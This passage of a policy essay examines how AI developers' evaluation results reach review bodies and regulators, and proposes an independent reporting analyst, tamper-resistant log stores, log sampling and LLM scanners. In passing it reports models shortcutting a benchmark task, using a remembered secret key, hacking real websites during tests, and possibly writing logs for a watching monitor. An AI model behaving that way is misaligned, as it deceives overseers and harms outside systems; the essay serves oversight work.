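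A company can follow the arrangement exactly and still let one team run the tests, write the summary and give it to the people who judge the results. Internal auditors would check whether the procedures were adequate, but the Code doesn't require them to compare a summary with the logs. The Code also doesn't specify who decides on a release. The developer only has to explain to the regulator how it made the decision.

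The Code does more for the quality of the tests. Evaluators should have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. They should also have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A producing team with these resources would be less likely to conclude from a broken test that a model is safe, even if nobody else checked its work.

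### When outsiders must test a model

Under the Code, independent outside evaluators must test a model too, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe, or if the developer finds nobody qualified after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

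Under the Code, outside evaluators should get adequate access, information and time, and the same standard applies to the developer's own evaluators. Where appropriate, this includes the model's visible reasoning, a version with the fewest safeguards, and past test results. The Code doesn't mention the logs from those past tests, so outside evaluators may be unable to check the developer's summary of them.

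The Code does require a limited separation between the developer and outside evaluators. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for their questions.

The evaluators' reports go into the Model Report, which the developer submits to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. The Code gives them no similar channel to the company's board or review body.

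An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer can't control its conclusions. It is unclear how much paid work an evaluator can accept before it becomes dependent. In June 2026 the AI Office was still seeking experts' views on requirements for independence and qualifications, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

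### Five transcripts for the regulator

The Code's most relevant rule sets out what a developer must report in its Model Report. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, "to facilitate independent interpretation" of the results, and must provide a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one. It must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and explain how it scored each evaluation and how it tried to draw out the model's abilities.

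Someone who reads five transcripts can find a common problem but will usually miss a rare one. In the invented hacking test described earlier, the team excluded 60 of 200 attempts because of crashes and refusals, and reclassified 6 others as cheating. Five transcripts drawn at random from all 200 would have an 84% chance of including at least one excluded attempt, but only a 14% chance of including one reclassified as cheating. The AI Office would need 78 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a case of cheating.

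These figures assume that the sample is drawn from every attempt. The Code doesn't specify who draws the sample, or whether the developer must include runs it has thrown out. If the developer drew only from the 140 attempts it counted, the AI Office would not see any crashes or refusals.

The samples also arrive late, because the developer doesn't have to submit the report until it puts the model on the market. With the AI Office's agreement, it can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report. The Code doesn't require anyone to give the samples to the developer's own review body, although the developer has to prepare them anyway and could easily share them before the decision.

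### Legal force

The AI Act is binding, but the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Even adhering to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's first objective.

As passed in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It is unclear whether the Commission had used either power by early December 2026.

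### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of three state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Both acts place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

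Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal governance, but the company can decide who runs the evaluations and who writes them up. The framework must also describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment, so a company that seldom used outsiders could presumably comply by saying so in its framework.

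Before a release, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. These laws therefore let more people read the developer's summary but give them nothing to check it against. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban would cover an invented result, but it would be much harder to use against a team that picked the most reassuring of several defensible figures.

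The state laws could still make a voluntary separation enforceable. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, explains that developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company wrote in its framework that an analyst outside the launch team prepares every report to its review body, California could penalise it for letting the launch team prepare one. The company could later change the framework, and the maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

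Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, goes further. It uses what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template, and adds an annual audit by an independent third party from 1 January 2028. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

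The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. An auditor could take this to mean checking a published risk summary against the logs, or only confirming that the developer published one. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The developer receives the full report and sends the state a redacted copy.

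| Law or code | Must someone outside the producing team check the results? | Must that person see logs? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Outsiders run their own tests, with two exceptions | Not stated for outsiders; the AI Office gets samples | The AI Office, through the developer's report |
| California | No | No | No check required |
| New York, from 2027 | No | No | No check required |
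| Illinois, audit from 2028 | An auditor checks compliance with the Act | Only if reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form |

Self-assessment is also the norm elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found self-assessment in 90. Only 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, and some of those let developers choose self-assessment instead.

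### Standards for outside evaluators

AEF-1, the standard Transluce is using to document its work at OpenAI, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, covering matters such as independence, access and transparency. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum, including Transluce, METR, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio. These organisations know from experience how a developer can limit an evaluation, though they also benefit from better terms for evaluators.

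A common standard makes evaluations easier to compare. An evaluator that had less access than the standard requires can report the shortfall in terms readers already know. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and it covers outsiders' work with a developer, not how the developer's own team reports to its review body. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions, and AEF-1 could gain legal weight if the office uses them in its requirements for evaluators.

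The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a kind of outside assessment that confirms a developer's own evaluations or claims, which is closer to what a review body needs. Assessors may check how the developer ran a test and whether the results support its conclusion, so an assessor with the logs could find the 60 excluded attempts. The forum recommends such assessments only "where appropriate", and its members decide when that is.

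### How OpenAI says it complies

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets these rules. It is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document adds little about who prepares the evidence. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside evaluators, whereas the Code requires outside testing unless an exception applies. The company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available and appropriate, outside experts. The AI Office's view of a model therefore depends partly on the group's judgement, which depends on the reports the group received.

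For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk. OpenAI doesn't specify what evidence that board sees, which executive holds the monitoring role, or who compiles the evaluation results. The fuller framework may answer these questions, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy under the Code. In California, the state can enforce only the public document, which contains no promise to separate the evaluators from whoever writes up their results.

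### Why drug companies follow guidance

Medicine has few binding rules that require this separation. US regulations seldom require a monitoring committee, and the statistician's independence is a recommendation in FDA guidance, which sponsors may lawfully ignore. Sponsors mostly follow the guidance anyway, especially in the trials used to decide whether a drug is approved.

The main reason is probably that a company can't sell a new drug until the regulator accepts its evidence. If the FDA suspects that interim results influenced a change to a trial, it can give the whole trial less weight. A company that doesn't pay for an outside statistician therefore risks losing years of work.

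Regulators can also obtain the committee's records afterwards, so a sponsor that slanted a report would risk someone comparing it with the data years later.

AI developers face much weaker pressure. They don't need approval from the AI Office or a US state before a release, and the federal review process that President Trump created by executive order in June 2026 is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins notes. A regulator that doubts a developer's summary can usually act only once the model is in use. The AI Office could still copy part of the FDA's approach under its existing powers, by giving less weight to results that a launch team prepared and asking the developer for several hundred transcripts instead of five.

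## What would an equivalent firewall look like inside an AI developer?

A developer could copy the half of the trial firewall that stops a sponsor from shaping what the judges see. A reporting analyst outside the launch team would work from logs that the producing team can't alter and send the results straight to the review body. The developer mostly couldn't copy the half that keeps interim results from the sponsor, because it has to see its test results to fix the model.

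### What carries over from trials

A little secrecy is still useful. Google DeepMind's assurance group, for example, withholds test questions from the model's developers. The team producing the results also shouldn't know in advance which logs the review body will read, because it could take more care over those.

An AI evaluation has no treatment arms, so there is no randomisation code for the analyst to hold. The producing team can compute every table itself, so the analyst's independence must depend on access rules and reporting lines. This also lets two groups compute the same figure separately, and the review body can ask them to explain any difference.

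Without trial arms, an AI evaluation also has no built-in comparison, so somebody has to choose a baseline for each result, and should do so before seeing it.

A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but a model changes while evaluators test it, and one report may combine results from several checkpoints. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine earlier checkpoints, training records and the developer's response to warning signs, as well as the final model.

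AI evaluations also produce far more text. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens on a single task. At two minutes a page, one person would need 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens.

AI tests are easy to repeat. A clinical trial's monitoring committee can't have the same patients treated again, but a review body that has doubts about 60 broken runs can ask for 60 new ones.

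### The design, step by step

Nobody appears to have published a complete design of this kind, so the one below combines several sources. The analyst's role comes from trials, mainly as Fisher and colleagues describe it. The reporting line comes from internal audit, which Schuett (2023) recommended for AI developers in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Several of the checks come from *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes them for outside auditors.

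#### 1. Fix the analysis plan before testing

Each evaluation needs a short written plan, which should state:

- the checkpoint, its safeguards, its tools and its token budget
- the number of attempts at each task
- how to count crashes, refusals and runs in which the model cheats
- the main figure, the baseline and the threshold

The evaluation plan covers the choices that can move a score across a threshold. The producing team drafts the plan because that team knows the tests, the reporting analyst checks it, and the review body receives a dated copy before the first run.

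Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because its best ones changed too often. But a rule for counting refusals can stay the same when the tasks change. Similarly, in Pilditch and colleagues' Transect, an analyst writes one configuration for a whole family of evaluations, such as simulated network attacks, and reuses it. The team should also be free to depart from the plan, because tests break in unexpected ways. If it does, the report would give both the planned and new figures and explain the change.

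#### 2. Send logs to a store that the producing team can't edit

The testing software gives each run a number when it starts and copies the log to a central store as the run proceeds. The producing team can read the stored logs but can't change or delete them. A missing log leaves a gap in the numbering, so a team can't secretly run a danger test five times and keep only the lowest score. The analyst can also compare the store with the company's records of computing use, which should reveal any large test missing from the store.

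*Frontier AI Auditing* reserves tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure for the highest of its four levels of assurance, which is meant to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors. In January 2026, the paper described that level as infeasible. Normal access controls could prevent the more ordinary problem of a hurried team tidying its own files, if someone outside the team holds the administrator's rights.

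The store should also include broken runs. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs when they prepared logs for a study of refusals. That is sensible in research, but before a release the reviewers need to know how many runs were removed and why, so the analyst should do the filtering and report it.

#### 3. Put the analyst outside the launch's chain of command

The analyst shouldn't answer to anyone responsible for meeting the launch date. Like internal auditors, the analyst could report to the board, in this case through a committee. The committee would have to approve the analyst's appointment, pay and dismissal, a protection that the FDA's draft guidance doesn't give trial statisticians. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* also warns against letting people audit controls they recently helped design, so recruits from the team that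 produces the results would need a cooling-off period.

In practice, "the analyst" would be a small team, like the one Boehringer Ingelheim has for unblinded trial data, because the work requires statistics, programming and knowledge of fields such as biology.

The analyst's team computes the tables from the store, using code it controls. If the producing team wrote the code and the analyst only ran it, this would be the "black box" arrangement that Kerr criticised in trials. The analyst can reuse the producing team's scoring program but should check some of its scores by hand and rerun a few of the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes such reruns at the second of its four levels, where auditors should be able to detect cherry-picked results.

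#### 4. Let the producing team comment but not edit

The producing team receives the report at the same time as the review body and has, for example, two working days to respond in a separate signed note. If the note shows that the analyst used the wrong file, the analyst issues a correction and keeps the earlier version on record. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

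Some comments mix fact and argument, such as "The tools crashed on those 60 runs, so they shouldn't count." The analyst can check whether the tools crashed, but reviewers should hear the argument for excluding the runs from the people making it.

Companies often see a draft before anyone else, so sending both groups the report at the same time is stricter than usual. The reviewers will sometimes see an embarrassing mistake, but nobody can negotiate over the wording first.

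#### 5. Give the review body the report, a right to question and a sample of logs

Reviewers receive the full report, including the results under the main alternative counting rules. They can question the analyst directly, ask for new analyses, and hold part of their meeting without anyone from the launch team. If the producing team withholds something without a good reason, the reviewers should assume it would have been unfavourable. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors treat unjustified refusals of access the same way.

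The reviewers also receive a random sample of logs. The analyst's team reads the whole sample and describes what it found. Each reviewer then reads perhaps ten of the same logs, chosen at random, to judge whether the descriptions are fair.

Urgent findings shouldn't wait for the report. An analyst who finds a model attacking a real website should tell the company's security staff and the review body the same day.

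### How many logs should someone read?

Suppose a fraction p of the logs shows some problem, such as a model tampering with its test environment. The chance that a random sample of n logs contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because the sample misses the problem only if all n logs are free of it, and each is free of it with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.5%, 300 logs give a chance of about 78%, and 600 give about 95%. For a 95% chance with a rare problem, a good approximation is to divide 3 by p.

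The formula covers only whether the sample includes a bad log. The reader also has to recognise the problem, which can require knowing what the test was for. Mohl and colleagues describe a task in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, that required the model to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the graphing code and never ran the programs. A reader who checked only the answer would have counted the run as a success.

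Sometimes even an informed reader can't decide how to judge a result. In a hacking test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data to break into a program. Two AI readers noticed, but neither they nor the human grader was sure whether this was a fault in the test or a fair use of public knowledge.

If a reader recognises only a share s of the problem logs, the chance of detecting the problem falls to 1 − (1 − ps)^n. The table gives the results for a problem in 0.5% of logs.

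| Logs in the sample | Chance that at least one shows the problem | Chance of detection if the reader recognises 80% | Chance of detection if the reader recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 78% | 70% | 53% |
| 600 | 95% | 91% | 78% |
| 1,200 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

A reader who misses half the problem logs therefore has to read about twice as many logs for the same chance of finding one. Mohl and colleagues use the same arithmetic to plan checks for problems that occur in 5% of logs. For a 95% chance of detection, a reader who misses no problems would need to read 59 logs, and a reader who misses half would need to read 119.

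One sample from the whole store could include too few logs from a small but important test. If a developer drew 300 logs from 40,000, a hacking test with 200 runs would contribute 1.5 logs on average. The analyst should therefore draw a separate sample from every test that bears on a threshold.

The analyst can add logs that look odd. Dubois and colleagues suggest runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. These runs are good places to look for faults, but the analyst should report them separately, because a sample chosen for oddness can't show how common a problem is.

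Random sampling is poor at finding very rare events. In 2026 Anthropic found three incidents of models hacking real websites among 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access. If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 600 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including one. A reader might have noticed the open connection in many of the other logs, but only if they knew that the test should have been sealed off. Somebody would have had to search every log to find the incidents.

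### Using AI systems to read the logs

In this design, language models search every log. Dubois and colleagues call any automated method of detecting patterns in logs a scanner. The reporting analyst runs the scanners, choosing the model, writing its instructions and keeping a record of both. If the team producing the results ran them, it could narrow the definition of cheating until few runs matched, perhaps without meaning to.

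#### How well they work

Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four faults that can spoil a test and compared the scanners' results with 742 human judgements. They ran each scanner with two models.

| Fault | Cases GPT-5.4 caught | GPT-5.4 flags that were correct | Cases Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6 flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model could get at the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
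| The task was easy to guess | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Tools failed | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Some of these figures are very uncertain because there were few real cases. The 74% for tool failures, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 100%. The people who judged the logs could also see the scanners' results, which may have made the scanners look better than they were. But Mohl and colleagues made little effort to optimise the scanners, and newer models may do better.

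The scanners still found real faults, including weaknesses in CORE-Bench that the researchers believe nobody had reported. The scanners are most useful for deciding what people should read.

Suppose a developer has 40,000 logs, of which 200 show a problem. A scanner that performs as GPT-5.4 did on accessible answers would catch 70% of the problem logs and wrongly flag 16% of the clean ones. It would flag about 6,500 logs, 140 of them correctly, so a person would read about 46 flagged logs for each real case, compared with about 200 logs in a random sample. With Sonnet 4.6's rates, the person would read about 25 flagged logs for each real case, but the scanner would miss 116 of the 200 problem logs.

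Which scanner is better depends on what the analyst wants to know. Kirgis and colleagues advise that a search for rare, dangerous incidents should miss as few cases as possible, since people can check the flags and discard false alarms. An analyst estimating how often something happens, or what causes it, has to control both missed cases and false alarms.

#### Testing a scanner

Before relying on a scanner, the analyst should test it against human judgement. Dubois and colleagues recommend taking logs from every category the scanner uses, including logs it didn't flag, because checking only flagged logs can't reveal what the scanner missed. People then label the logs, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers, and the analyst compares their labels with the scanner's. The analyst has to repeat the test whenever the scanner's model changes, since another model may respond differently to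 the same instructions.

Finding enough real cases is the hard part. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 confirmed cases would measure a good scanner's detection rate to within 8.5 percentage points. To find that many, people would have to read about 1,000 logs if 10% of logs show the problem, or 20,000 if 0.5% do.

For rare problems, the analyst can plant cases instead. Mohl and colleagues did this while developing their scanners, for example by giving models the correct solution in advance. But the models often ignored the solution and did the task honestly, so there was little in the log for a scanner to find. A person should confirm that each planted problem is visible in the log before the analyst counts a miss against the scanner.

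#### How scanners fail

Dubois and colleagues list several ways a scanner can fail. It may start doing the task in the log instead of grading it, or refuse to assess the log at all. It may report something that isn't in the log, which happens less if it has to cite the relevant lines. It may also miss material in a long log, so the analyst should break long logs into parts.

Scanners also make mistakes when they lack information about how a test works. In a customer-service test, one speaker gave the other an order number, and GPT-5.4 flagged this as a leaked answer. Sonnet 4.6 did not flag it, because it interpreted the exchange as a service agent helping a customer who didn't know the number. GPT-5.4 also marked missing software in CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing the software was part of the task. A test's designers could prevent many of these errors by explaining the test in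 the scanner's instructions.

Running two different models is a better check than running one model twice. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other much more than GPT-5.4 agreed with Sonnet 4.6, so a second run would probably repeat many of the same mistakes. Dubois and colleagues add that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. A developer should therefore use at least one scanner based on another company's model. If it doesn't want to send its logs to a competitor, it can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

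Some people object that using one unreliable model to check another only moves the unreliability to the checker. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible for conspicuous behaviour, such as an attempt to delete files. It is less convincing when a capable model suspects that another model will read its log and writes the log with that in mind, which is one reason to have people read a random sample of logs.

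### Three versions

A developer could employ the analyst directly, hire an outside analyst to work from its logs, or have an outside body run the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives very uncertain cost estimates for audits of increasing depth, but not for these three arrangements. The dollar figures in the table are its estimates for the audits that match them most closely.

| Version | Likely cost | Main protection | Main weakness |
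|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal analyst | Salaries of a small team | The producing team can't shape the report | Senior executives can still put pressure on the analyst |
| Outside analyst using the developer's logs | About $1 million or more for several months | The analyst's career doesn't depend on the developer's executives | The analyst knows less about the tests and may want another contract |
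| Outside body running its own tests | $300,000–$600,000 for a limited set; several million a year with continuous access | The developer controls neither the tests nor the scoring | New tests don't show whether the developer's own report was fair |

An internal analyst is the easiest to introduce because no logs have to leave the company, but it would still be a large change for many developers. In another version of their scoring, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave seven of twelve developers' safety frameworks zero for internal audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers internal audit too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders alone. But a review body that only wants to know whether the launch team has shaped a report needs less reassurance, and an internal analyst could provide much of it.

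An outside analyst gives better protection against pressure from the top. If the chief executive wants a launch to go ahead, an internal analyst may worry about future promotions even if the board supports the analyst. The outside analyst needs to be able to read any log in the store, because someone who sees only the logs the company selects can judge little better than someone who reads the company's summary.

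An outside body that runs the tests can find dangerous abilities that the developer's own badly designed tests would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends running such tests where the company can't watch them, so that it can't train later models to pass them. But an outside body will rarely have the time or knowledge to repeat everything the developer did, so the review body will still depend on the developer's report for the rest. Outside testing therefore works better as an addition to a reporting analyst than as a replacement.

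*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* favours having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. A developer could adapt this by having its internal analyst report on every release and an outside analyst check a few of those reports against the store each year. If the outside analyst chose the reports without warning, the internal analyst would have to prepare each one as though it might be checked.

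A company can also change versions as it grows. The same paper gives the example of Monzo, a British bank that outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

### Objections

#### The analyst will know less than the producing team

The main objection to outside statisticians in trials was also that they lacked context, and the errors scanners made for the same reason suggest that the objection applies to AI. The design addresses it by letting the producing team write the tests, draft the plan and comment on the report. The analyst should also attend design meetings and watch some of the tests.

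The analyst will still miss things that an insider would notice. Schuett makes a similar point about internal audit, whose value depends on whether the auditors can identify ineffective practices. A developer that gave the job to junior staff would get a tidy report that offered little protection. The work needs people who are qualified to be on the producing team, so that team loses skilled people it could have used.

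#### More people will see dangerous material

Logs from a biology test may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and other logs may reveal how to get past a model's safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* puts logs and evaluation records in its most sensitive category of information. It suggests monitored rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different people. Apollo Research similarly limits sensitive information in its own work to as few people as is practical.

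Using an internal analyst gives only a handful more people access to the logs. The company could show reviewers their sample of the logs on its own devices in a monitored room, and limit the biology logs to reviewers who need them.

If the most dangerous passages have to be blacked out, the analyst should do it and report how much is missing. The producing team shouldn't, because it could also remove embarrassing material. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That may sometimes be necessary, but the analyst should do it sparingly because it gives the reviewers another summary to take on trust.

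#### Releases will take longer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. It says a rapid audit review takes six to eight weeks, which would take up to half of that interval. A developer couldn't start such a review from scratch before each launch.

The reporting analyst would have a head start, because the plan and the code for the tables would be ready before testing began and the logs would arrive as the tests ran. Boehringer's internal team can get from a data snapshot to a committee meeting in less than two weeks, and an AI developer might be able to move about as quickly. Reading 300 logs at an hour each would take five people about a week and a half, though the longest logs would need much more time or an automated scanner.

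Late changes to the model are harder to handle. If the developer retrains it three days before launch, much of the report will describe a model that won't be released. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and expire when something important changes, but notes that there is no agreement yet on which changes matter. A practical rule would be to repeat a fixed set of tests on the final model and rerun the rest if the results differ from the earlier ones by more than chance would explain. This will sometimes delay a launch, and a company that never accepts such a delay isn't really using the report to decide whether to launch.

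#### Whoever pays the analyst will influence the report

Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit function. Letting the board decide the analyst's pay and dismissal would help, although a board that shares the chief executive's priorities may not use that power. Employees who own shares also have a conflict of interest, because they gain from a successful launch. Apollo Research recuses staff who have a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. A developer could hardly do the same with its own employees, but it could pay the analyst's team in cash instead of new shares.

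An outside analyst has an incentive to please its client. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Other industries treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. With so few leading AI developers, a specialist firm may be unable to stay below that limit.

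Fixed terms of several years would help, because the analyst couldn't lose the contract over a single report. The analyst should also be able to reach the board without going through management, as Transluce can at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend directly on the companies they audit. Until such a method exists, the random sample gives the reviewers some protection against a captured analyst, provided that someone other than the analyst draws it.
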